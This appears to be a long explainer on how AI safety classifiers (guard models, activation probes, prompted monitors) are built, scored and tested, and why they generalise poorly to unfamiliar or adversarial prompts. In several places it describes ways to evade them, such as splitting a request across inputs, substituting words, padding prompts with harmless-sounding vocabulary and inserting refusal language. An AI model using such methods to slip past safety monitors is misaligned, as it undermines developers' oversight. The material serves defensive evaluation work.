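# Testing and improving how safety classifiers generalise to indirect, multi-turn and adversarial requests for sensitive information

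## What a safety classifier does and how it is scored

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, a response or a whole conversation as harmful or harmless under a written policy. Companies that offer large language models run such classifiers beside the model that answers users (the guarded model) to catch attempts to extract information that the guarded model should withhold. The classifier only produces a score or a label, and the company decides what happens to flagged content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an openly available classifier for prompts, lists blocking, routing, logging, escalation and extra review among the options. The AI company Anthropic routes flagged biology questions from its Claude Fable 5 model to Opus 5, a model with less biological skill, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

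### What counts as sensitive

The first kind of sensitive information is hazardous knowledge, meaning help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with cyberattacks. The second is private data. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists financial details, health records, passwords and internal business documents among the things a model may disclose. The third is hidden instructions, chiefly the system prompt, a text that an application's developer places before the conversation and that users normally do not see. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a ranked list of security risks for applications built on language models. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition ranks sensitive information disclosure second and "hidden context exposure" eighth.

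Developers disagree about whether hidden instructions need guarding. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not try to stop people from extracting them. A firm that has written customer details into a system prompt would presumably want to keep it secret.

Most of the published evidence concerns hazardous knowledge. Even *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a broad comparison of 14 openly available classifiers, left out test items on privacy and security but kept those on violence, hate speech, self-harm and similar topics. Findings about weapons questions may only partly apply to private data, because a home address looks the same whether or not the person asking has a right to it.

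### Where classifiers sit and how they are built

A safety classifier can read the prompt and act before the guarded model starts to answer, or read the response and stop it midway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system with one classifier of each kind. The response classifier gives a new score at every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts the answer off once the score passes a set level.

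An attacker can evade a classifier that reads only prompts by scattering a request through innocent material, so that it comes together only when the guarded model begins to answer. If the classifier reads only responses, the attacker can get the model to answer in substitute words, which look harmless without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that both methods worked against Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the prompt that produced it. Attackers working for bounties then found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, roughly half the rate for the older pair (13 in 695,000). A vulnerability was serious if one attack got more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The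 comparison is uncertain because two is a small count and the two systems guarded different Claude models.

Many safety classifiers are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) for this one job. Meta's Llama Guard of 2023 set the pattern for openly available ones. A prompted language model needs no further training. The developer gives a general-purpose model the conversation and written instructions for judging it, and can change the policy by editing those instructions. The drawback is cost. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out that using a model as capable as the guarded one to check every interaction could double the bill.

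A probe avoids most of that computation. It is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes internally for each token, instead of the text. The simplest version, a linear probe, gives a token with activations x the score σ(w·x + b), where the weights w and offset b are learned in training and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The guarded model has already computed x, so the probe adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters, against 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. However, developers have to train a new probe for each guarded model because activation patterns differ between models.

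It is less clear how probes compare with language models that read the text. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that their best probes detected cyberattack prompts about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they consider language models more robust on unfamiliar material. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe built at Reflection AI caught 93.1% of harmful passages in records of AI agents at work, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7%, with the alarm threshold set to flag at most 5% of a sample of harmless records. Part of the probe's lead probably comes from familiarity with this kind of record, because it was trained on over a million labelled passages and the same automated pipeline supplied the training and test records.

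Companies combine these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes fast classifiers, some of them probes, that scan every conversation for biological, chemical or cyber content. They pass what they flag to a slower language model, which decides whether to block the response. In Anthropic's version, a probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system refuses 0.05%.

Separately from the classifier, developers train the guarded model itself to refuse harmful requests. Users often can't tell which safeguard blocked a request, but a tester needs to know. When Sharma and colleagues tried a set of jailbreaks (defined below) aimed at chemical-weapons information, 86% got past a Claude model that had only its trained refusals, and under 5% got past once classifiers were added. Refusal training has improved since then. On OpenAI's most severe biology prompts, GPT-6 Astra responded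 safely 99.8% of the time without the classifiers, up from 94.3% for its predecessor. As refusals improve, it gets easier to credit a classifier with catches that the guarded model would have made alone, so the two need separate scores. OpenAI also trains them separately, to make it less likely that both fail on the same prompt.

### From policy to threshold

Training a classifier begins with the policy. Sharma and colleagues write theirs as two lists of plain-language categories, one harmful and one harmless. Acquiring restricted chemicals is on the harmful list, for example, and explaining high-school chemistry is on the harmless one. They found the harmless list essential for limiting needless refusals. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four grades, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as secure coding. Work like penetration testing (breaking into a system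 to find its weaknesses) falls in between. Whether it is legitimate or criminal depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and the text of a request may not reveal either.

Policies also change. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote its biology policy, made new training data to match and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%. A prompt that was correctly flagged under the old policy can be a false alarm under the new one, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which policy was used to measure it.

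The next step is to collect labelled examples. People can write and label them, but language models now do much of this work. In Sharma and colleagues' procedure, a model writes requests and answers for every category in the policy, and further steps create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and applying known attack styles. Alfano and colleagues had a language model split each conversation into passages and take each passage through a fixed tree of policy questions. They left a passage unlabelled if the possible outcomes disagreed. This keeps uncertain labels out of the training data, but the 93.1% above therefore covers only passages on which the labelling model reached a firm answer.

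The third step is fitting. For an example with label y (1 if harmful, 0 if harmless) and score p, the usual penalty, called cross-entropy, is

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

A harmful example that scores 0.9 receives a penalty of about 0.1, and one that scores 0.1 receives a penalty of about 2.3. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until the total penalty over the training examples is small. Prompts outside the training set do not affect this total, so training does not directly correct mistakes on them.

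Last, the developer picks a threshold, and the classifier flags any case that scores above it. Developers usually choose the threshold by capping the share of harmless traffic the classifier may flag. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues set several of their thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

A classifier's training distribution is the mix of prompts from which its training examples came. Distribution shift is any difference between those prompts and the ones the classifier meets later. It can be innocent, as when users start pasting in long documents, or deliberate, as when someone notices which wordings get flagged and avoids them. A held-out test measures the classifier on data that its developers kept out of training, and its value depends heavily on what they kept out. Keeping out a whole dataset or class of attack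 can reveal the effect of a shift, but keeping out a random tenth of the examples can't, because those examples still come from the training distribution. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on nine kinds of data, four of which (long harmless documents, long attacks, existing jailbreaks and automated attacks) had no counterpart in training. They also chose the threshold on a third, separate set to avoid tuning it on the test data.

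### Counting the errors

A flag on a harmful case is a true positive, and a flag on a harmless one is a false positive. A harmful case that goes through is a false negative, and a harmless one that goes through is a true negative. The rates that matter most are

true positive rate = true positives / all harmful cases

false positive rate = false positives / all harmless cases.

Many papers call the true positive rate "recall". The false negative rate is 100% minus recall, and the true negative rate is 100% minus the false positive rate.

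Suppose a classifier scores ten prompts, five of them harmful under the policy. The scores here are invented.

| Score | Prompt | Label | Flagged at 0.70 | Flagged at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Direct request for weapons help | harmful | yes | yes |
| 0.91 | Direct request for malware | harmful | yes | yes |
| 0.74 | Weapons request in another language | harmful | yes | yes |
| 0.66 | Student asks how nerve agents affect the body | harmless | no | yes |
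| 0.42 | Malware request framed as fiction | harmful | no | yes |
| 0.35 | Question about patching a known software flaw | harmless | no | no |
| 0.20 | Question about storing household bleach | harmless | no | no |
| 0.15 | Weapons request that never names its subject | harmful | no | no |
| 0.08 | Request for a soup recipe | harmless | no | no |
| 0.03 | Request to shorten a cover letter | harmless | no | no |

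With a threshold of 0.70, the classifier catches three of the five harmful prompts, so its true positive rate is 60% and its false negative rate is 40%. Its false positive rate is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 catches the harmful prompt with the fictional framing but also flags the student's harmless prompt. The true positive rate rises to 80%, the false negative rate falls to 20%, and the false positive rate rises to 20%. Catching the last harmful prompt would require a threshold below 0.15, which would flag three in five harmless prompts. To catch it without those false positives, the classifier has to learn to score it higher.

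Catching more harmful prompts can mean wrongly flagging many more harmless ones. Qwen Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, has a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Harsh and colleagues found that it caught 47% of harmful prompts when they counted "controversial" as safe and 84% when they counted it as unsafe. Their figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 7% to 46%. The harmless prompts in that benchmark all came from one collection, labelled by an automatic toxicity score, so the rates would be different on ordinary traffic. Error rates also depend on which prompts are in the denominator. Their charts show Qwen Guard missing 8.8% when "controversial" counts as unsafe, but that is a share of all prompts, including harmless ones. It missed 16% of the harmful prompts.

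The AUC is a common way to compare classifiers without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half, so a perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The five harmful and five harmless prompts make 25 pairs. The top three harmful prompts each score above all five harmless ones, the prompt with the fictional framing scores above four, and the prompt with the unnamed subject scores above two. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.84.

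A classifier can have a high AUC and still miss every harmful prompt at the threshold an operator needs. If one harmless prompt in a hundred scores above every harmful prompt, and the rest score below every harmful prompt, the AUC is 0.99. But an operator who can flag at most 0.1% of harmless traffic must set the threshold above most of those high-scoring harmless prompts. Every harmful prompt scores below that threshold, so the classifier flags none of them.

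When harmful conversations are rare, a classifier can have low precision, the share of its flags that are correct, even if it makes few mistakes on harmless ones. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 0.1% of the rest produces 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is about one in twelve.

### The task

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to give information its safeguards should withhold. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need reliable answers at many successive steps. A multi-turn attack spreads the attempt over several messages, each of which may look harmless alone. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) describes the usual pattern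 as a gradual drift toward the harmful request.

Every rate above was measured on prompts that somebody had already collected and labelled. Operators need the false negative rate on attempts that nobody has collected yet, including some by people who have seen earlier attempts fail. The two rates can differ widely. In Harsh and colleagues' comparison, Qwen Guard caught all 103 harmful prompts from one public collection, HarmBench, but only 84 of the 154 from another, StrongREJECT. Someone who had tested on HarmBench alone would have expected almost no misses. Testers therefore have to estimate how a safety classifier will perform on a collection they haven't seen, and then improve that performance without wrongly flagging too many harmless requests.

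## Why training on a narrow set of prompts leaves gaps

A classifier can label all its training examples correctly using a rule that has little to do with harm. Training only lowers the total penalty on those examples, and any feature found in the harmful ones but not the harmless ones will lower it. If that feature isn't what makes a request harmful, it is a shortcut, and the classifier will mislabel harmful requests that lack the feature and harmless ones that have it.

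### How fitting leads to the wrong rule

Suppose a toy classifier adds 2 points if a prompt contains a trigger word such as "kill" and 1.5 points if it uses how-to phrasing, then subtracts 2. It flags any prompt with a total above 0. In its training set, every harmful prompt is a how-to question with a trigger word, and no harmless prompt contains a trigger word. The harmful prompts all total 1.5, while the harmless ones total −0.5 if they ask how to do something and −2 if they don't. The classifier makes no mistakes in training, and it would also make none on a random tenth of the same data held out for testing.

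Suppose someone asks "How to kill a Python process", a question about stopping a computer program. The prompt totals 1.5, so the classifier flags it. Someone else asks for weapons help as part of a scene for a novel, with no trigger word or how-to phrasing. That request totals −2, so the classifier misses it. Since −2 is the lowest possible total, a threshold low enough to catch this request would flag every prompt.

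More training on the same examples wouldn't help either. Suppose the classifier turns a total s into a score p = σ(s), as a linear probe does. The slope of the cross-entropy penalty with respect to s is then p − y, the score minus the label, and it determines how much each example changes the weights. A harmful prompt with a total of 1.5 has p = 0.82, so it still changes them a little. But the classifier can shrink the penalty without learning anything about intent, just by multiplying all three of its numbers by ten. The total then becomes 15, the size of the slope falls below one in a million, and the example has almost no further influence.

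*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes the same stall in classifiers generally. Once a classifier can use the easy feature to fit most examples confidently, the training penalty flattens out, and the classifier memorises the few exceptions. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives a similar account of training reasoning models to refuse. The model picks up on formatting and words like "exploit" early, and little training signal remains for learning to recognise intent.

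Real shortcuts come from the way people assemble datasets. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, examined the training data of WildGuard, an openly available guard model. They ranked each word w by how closely it goes with a label y, using the quantity

p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) ),

which is large when a word is common and turns up much more often with one label than with the other. The five items most closely tied to the "safe" label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Harmless prompts in that collection tend to be questions, and harmful ones tend to be commands. So how-to phrasing would lower the score there, the reverse of the toy example. Classifiers can even pick up signs of which dataset a prompt came from, as *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports.

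### The "False Sense of Security" experiments

The most thorough demonstration comes from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which tested probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers trained each probe on a model's activations at the last token of the prompt, using up to 500 prompts from a public harmful dataset and up to 500 from a public harmless one. The probes were more than 98% accurate on a randomly held-out fifth of the data.

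They then tried the probes on collections that had played no part in training. Two of these, HarmBench and AdvBench, contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is simply the true positive rate. The best result was 43%, and one probe caught nothing at all in HarmBench. Compared with familiar data, accuracy fell by between 56 and 99 percentage points. The results for Meta's Llama 3.1 are typical:

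| Guarded model | Harmful prompts in training | Accuracy on familiar data | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% |

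The probes on the larger Llama did worse, and the same happened with Google's Gemma 3. The probes also labelled most unfamiliar text harmless regardless of the request, which affects how to interpret a later experiment.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first compared them with a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that counts words and short word sequences and has no access to the language model. It scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, and mostly above 95%. Since word counts are enough to do well on familiar data, a near-perfect score there can't show that the probes detect anything deeper, though this doesn't prove that they rely on words.

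In a more direct experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts by swapping the dangerous terms for innocent ones and keeping the grammar and length. A question about making a bomb became one about making bread. These "cleaned" prompts are harmless, so the probes should let them through. They wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of them, an accuracy of only 8% to 37%. The test is severe because the probes had trained on the harmful collections that the cleaned prompts came from, and most of the wording was the same.

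GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, keeping the harmless meaning but changing the sentence patterns. Accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", the typical phrasing of a harmful dataset. This is plausible, but the recovery alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probes classified most unfamiliar text as harmless and almost any rewording might have reduced the false alarms. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts as well would have helped to settle the question.

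The last test used the harmless half of XSTest, which consists of innocent questions containing alarming words, including the one about the Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions. So the probes respond to trigger words as well as phrasing, the same two features the toy classifier used.

The failure depended little on which layer was probed or which type of classifier was used. Probes on the first, middle and last layers caught between 23% and 46% of AdvBench, and logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly on cleaned prompts as the original method. The language models could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the probes on their activations hadn't learned to use that distinction. When the researchers asked three of the models outright whether a prompt was harmful, the models identified 96% to 100% of the harmful prompts and nearly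 all the harmless ones.

These experiments are limited, though. A probe trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset can easily learn to tell those two datasets apart without learning what makes a request harmful. Companies train on far more varied material. The probes were also simpler than those Kramár and colleagues built, which combine many token positions instead of reading just one.

More varied training does seem to help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on all but one of 13 collections and tested them on the one left out. Their plain probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUC of 0.81 on HarmBench, and 0.91 when they appended a short instruction asking the model to classify the prompt. AUC isn't directly comparable with accuracy at a fixed threshold, but the probes clearly learned something useful that transferred to the unseen collection. David and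 Fomin are careful not to claim that the probes detect harmfulness as such.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more pessimistic result, with probe AUC falling from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the most predictive words were removed. Guessing would give an AUC of about 0.5, so the remaining words must have pushed the probe's scores in the wrong direction.

### Shortcuts in guard models

Guard models also take shortcuts, though the effect is usually weaker. When Tasawong and colleagues padded 683 harmful prompts with words typical of harmless ones, the number missed by NVIDIA's NemoGuard rose from about 40 to 135, and the number missed by WildGuard rose from about 5 to 20. Both models still caught most of the prompts, so they can't be relying on keywords alone.

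The researchers also tried to remove the shortcut. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, and subtracted a share of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score. Discounting the harmful-sounding words at full strength raised WildGuard's precision from 69% to 75% but lowered its recall from 94% to 86%. Discounting the harmless-sounding words lowered precision and raised recall. The words carry some information about harm, so ignoring them removes correct answers as well as mistakes.

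Classifiers that judge responses provide a clearer case. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined 21,286 responses to harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data. About half were refusals, and all of those were labelled harmless. This happens because developers collect harmless responses from a model that refuses and harmful ones from a model that doesn't. But a response can contain refusal language and still give harmful information. When the researchers added refusal language to harmful responses, WildGuard changed its verdict to harmless on 38% of the test cases. Adding unrelated sentences had that effect on under 1%. For a guard model trained on Aegis 2.0, a dataset with more varied harmless responses, the figures were 5.6% and 5.3%, so refusal language had almost the same effect as unrelated sentences.

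Feng and colleagues compared finished models that differ in several ways, so they couldn't isolate the training data as the cause. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) came closer to doing so in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. In the standard test for detecting these, seven numbers describing conversation position and text length were enough to reach an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98, without any information about the content.

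The researchers then changed only the classifier's training data. They added hard negatives (harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones). Some were the same moments in the same tasks without the injection, and others were harmless notices in the injection's formatting. They also added injected requests without the formatting. In applications included in the training data, false alarms fell from 59% to 17% on the first kind of hard negative and from 95% to 11% on the second, so the original training data must have caused most of the false alarms.

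Retraining only partly fixed the problem. In new applications, at the default threshold, the retrained probes flagged 58% of injections that lacked the usual formatting, compared with 89% before. The added examples removed one wrong rule the probes had learned, but did not guarantee that the new rule would work everywhere.

### Other reasons for misses

The simplest reason for a miss that doesn't involve a shortcut is that the form of attack never appeared in training. In a linear classifier whose weights all start at zero, a feature's weight stays at zero unless some training example contains that feature, so the classifier gives no weight to a disguise that no training prompt used. Attempts whose harm is visible only across several messages are a common example, because a classifier trained on single prompts has never seen one.

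Classifiers built on language models can do better than this, because the model may represent a new form of attack much like an old one. In *BASIS* (2026), probes trained on one of six types of prompt injection transferred well to the other five. Their average penalty on the unfamiliar types was typically 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.69 for guessing. However, all six types planted instructions in the same kinds of task, so they had a lot in common.

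A classifier may also be weaker than the model it guards. If the model can follow a rare language or a long chain of deductions and the classifier can't, the classifier has to judge a request it doesn't understand, and more training examples may not fix this. There is little direct evidence on this problem. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal representations before the model begins to answer. The paper acknowledges that the detector would miss a prompt whose harmful meaning emerges only after extended reasoning, and argues that every classifier that reads only prompts has the same limit. It doesn't measure how often this happens.

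A classifier's poor performance can look like a lack of ability when the cause is missing training data. *ReasoningShield* (2025) compares classifiers on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. GuardReasoner, a general guard model, had an F1 score (explained below) of 78.7 with 1 billion parameters and 80.6 with 8 billion. A 1-billion-parameter model built for this kind of text scored 87.5, so the right training data helped more here than an eightfold increase in size. A probe avoids any gap in reading ability between the classifier and the guarded model because it uses the guarded model's own activations, but experiments by Wang and colleagues show that this does little to guarantee that the probe will generalise.

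When policies are unclear, people often disagree about how to label requests for dual-use information, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. If they mark six in ten nearly identical requests as harmful, the classifier minimises its cross-entropy loss by giving all of them a score of 0.6. Small differences in wording then determine which requests pass the threshold. The classifier has fitted the labels as well as possible, so the fault lies in the policy or in how people applied it.

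In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) ran a trained guard model four times on every prompt in WildGuard's training set, and it was right all four times on 85% of them. They treated prompts it got right two or three times as near the boundary, and extra training on those raised the average score by only about half a percent. They also tested classifiers on policies that differ from the one in training, including some that contradict it, such as a policy that permits slurs in a game. WildGuard, whose input has no place for a policy, kept applying the one from training, and its average fell from 0.83 on ordinary safety tests to 0.69 on these.

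Finally, attackers choose their own prompts, so they can look for any shortcut the classifier has learned. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of prompts drawn at random from some class of attack. Someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A real attacker can do better by varying whatever worked. A gap that ordinary users would hardly ever hit can therefore account for most of the attempts that matter. Kale and Vishwanath note that an attacker who knows about a probe can search for inputs that make the activations look harmless, but they did not test against such attackers.

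### Whether larger or reasoning classifiers avoid the problem

These failures may be limited to small, crude classifiers. A larger guard model might interpret the request correctly, especially if it is a reasoning model, which writes out an argument before giving its label.

ARBITER, which Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, built on Llama 3.1 8B, is a good test of that reply. It writes the best case for a harmless reading of the prompt, then the best case for a harmful one, then weighs the two. This ought to discourage snap judgements based on a single word. The researchers trained separate versions on AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix (WildGuard's dataset) and ToxicChat, and tested each version on all three. They report F1, which combines precision and recall:

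F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives F1 (out of 100) for one training run, with the false negative rate and then the false positive rate in brackets.

| Training data | Tested on AEGIS 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 87.1 (14.0%, 13.5%) | 84.4 (15.5%, 12.3%) | 71.9 (22.1%, 3.0%) |
| WildGuardMix | 81.9 (7.8%, 38.5%) | 88.9 (13.7%, 6.2%) | 68.8 (12.2%, 5.2%) |
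| ToxicChat | 80.1 (26.1%, 12.6%) | 73.9 (36.3%, 6.7%) | 82.2 (9.7%, 2.3%) |

F1 depends on the proportion of test prompts that are harmful, so it is best to compare scores within a column. In each column, the version with matching training data scores highest, by 4.5 to 15 points. This gap is much smaller than the drop in the simple probes' performance.

The error rates are more informative than F1. The WildGuardMix version flagged 6% of harmless prompts on its own test but 38% on AEGIS 2.0, despite an F1 of 81.9. The ToxicChat version instead missed more harmful prompts, with its miss rate rising from 10% to 36% when tested on WildGuardMix. Some of this probably reflects different labelling policies, and a classifier can't infer from a prompt which policy applies.

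ARBITER did much better than the probes on XSTest. The version trained on WildGuardMix flagged only 4.8% of the harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and it caught 97% of the harmful ones. But classifiers trained on WildGuardMix learn that questions are usually harmless, and XSTest's harmless prompts are mostly questions. Tasawong and colleagues found that WildGuard also did unusually well on XSTest, which they attributed to the similar wording. This shortcut can't fully explain the result, since XSTest's harmful prompts are also full of question words and WildGuard caught 92% of them. Even so, a low false positive rate on XSTest is weaker evidence for a classifier trained on WildGuardMix than for one that wasn't.

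It isn't clear that the reasoning is what helps. Islam and colleagues trained the same 8B model in several ways, and averaging their six scores on unfamiliar datasets gives:

| Training method | Average F1 on unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|
| No reasoning, ordinary training | 75.3 |
| Plain reasoning, ordinary training | 67.3 |
| Plain reasoning, reweighted training | 75.1 |
| Two-sided reasoning, ordinary training | 71.3 |
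| Two-sided reasoning, reweighted training (ARBITER) | 76.8 |

Plain reasoning with ordinary training did worse than no reasoning on all six. Ordinary training averages the penalty over every token, so a long argument outweighs the one-word verdict at the end. The reweighted version averages each part of the output separately and gives the verdict more weight. That change accounts for most of the recovery, and the full method scores only 1.5 points higher than the model that doesn't reason. The researchers didn't report results for a model with reweighting and no reasoning, so it's unclear how much the reasoning itself contributes.

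Other comparisons also find small gains from reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuardMix with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the average F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.841 on safety tests and from 0.845 to 0.878 on unfamiliar policies. A model they trained on a mixture of both modes did equally well on the safety tests with its reasoning switched off, at 0.847. Reasoning helped more when the policy changed, probably because the model then had new instructions to work through. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), two guard models that give only a label scored within a point of a reasoning model on text prompts.

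Model size helps somewhat more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Islam and colleagues also trained a 3B version of ARBITER, and the 8B version beat it in five of the six unfamiliar settings. The average gain was 5 points on unfamiliar data and 2 on familiar data, but a single setting accounts for over half of the 5-point gain. The 8B version still has all the gaps shown in the table above.

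Reasoning can make a classifier miss more harmful cases at the thresholds operators use. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, fine-tuned an 8B Llama model on safety data and tested it with and without reasoning. Its overall accuracy was higher with reasoning. But when they set the threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless cases, the model caught 13.8% of harmful ones with reasoning and 40.0% without.

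The cause is overconfidence. As the model writes its argument, its score drifts towards 0 or 1, even when the argument is wrong. In one example, the score for a harmless prompt rose from 9% "unsafe" to 99%. Once harmless prompts score as high as harmful ones, no threshold can separate them. Most papers on reasoning guard models report F1 at the default threshold, which doesn't reveal this problem.

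Training data also seems to matter more than reasoning in how much classifiers rely on shortcuts. Feng and colleagues found that refusal language changed WildGuard's verdict on 38% of harmful responses. It changed the verdict of the 8B GuardReasoner, which reasons but has nearly the same imbalance in its training data, on 16%. The rate was only 4.9% for a reasoning model trained on data derived from Aegis 2.0, and 5.6% for the model without reasoning trained on Aegis 2.0 itself.

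## Holding back whole datasets and attack types

A tester can find many of these gaps by training the classifier without any examples from one source, or without any attacks of one kind, and then testing it on what was left out. Most published scores instead come from a random split of the examples. Holding out a whole group requires no new prompts, so it is a sensible first test.

### Why a random split flatters a classifier

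Prompts from one source share a label, and usually the same few people wrote them or the same model generated them from a template. They also all went through the same formatting. A random split leaves prompts very similar to most test prompts in the training data, so a classifier can often label a test prompt correctly by recognising its source.

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) pooled nine public jailbreak collections, removed exact duplicates, and split the remaining 43,523 prompts in two ways. For the first split, they shuffled all the prompts and trained on 70%. For the second, they trained on four collections and tested on the other five. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each classifier caught.

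| Classifier | Random split | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (word and character counts) | 94.1% | 6.0% |
| LightGBM (word and character counts) | 95.9% | 26.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3 (small language model) | 95.5% | 47.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B (larger language model) | 97.1% | 66.5% |

The four classifiers score within three points of each other on the random split, so a developer would reasonably pick the cheapest. But on new sources, the best caught eleven times as many harmful prompts as the worst. A pipeline built around LightGBM gave 72% of the new harmful prompts a confidently harmless score, so passing only the uncertain cases to a better classifier would not have caught them.

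The second split changed the kind of attack as well as the source, because several of the five new collections consist of plain harmful requests, while the training collections are mostly jailbreaks. Only 100 of the 3,296 test prompts were harmless, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 98.5. The table therefore gives recall.

A held-out test can easily go wrong if test prompts end up in the training data. When the researchers trained Gemma on the random mix instead and tested it on the same five collections, its F1 rose from 79.5 to 99.7. But the mix drew on all nine collections, so about 70% of the test prompts were in the training data unless the researchers removed them.

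### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

*When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin of the security firm Zenity, holds out each dataset in turn. Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract hidden information, and harmless material such as office emails. He merged the small and large versions of one password game, which left 17 datasets to hold out. The classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the user's message.

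Call the datasets D₁ to D_K. For each dataset Dᵢ, the tester trains a classifier f₋ᵢ on all the others and scores it on Dᵢ:

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

LODO stands for "leave one dataset out", and M is whatever measure the tester prefers, such as accuracy or AUC. With 17 datasets, the tester has to train 17 classifiers. A linear probe takes minutes to train, but training a large guard model 17 times can be impractical, so a developer might hold out groups of datasets instead.

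Fomin compared this with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the shuffled data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The AUC fell from 0.996 with cross-validation to 0.912 with whole datasets left out, so the chance that a random harmful prompt scores below a random harmless one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The drop was similar for Gemma 3 27B (0.999 to 0.920) and about twice as large for two small Qwen models (0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829).

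Some of the drop may come from how Fomin calculated it. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so they have no AUC of their own, and he pooled the scores from all 17 classifiers. A score of 0.6 from one classifier may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. Results for single datasets avoid this problem, though they depend on the threshold, which was 0.5 throughout. Six datasets came with their own test sets, so we can compare results on a familiar source with results on an unfamiliar one.

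| Dataset | Content | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Harmless office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
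| SafeGuard | Injections and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

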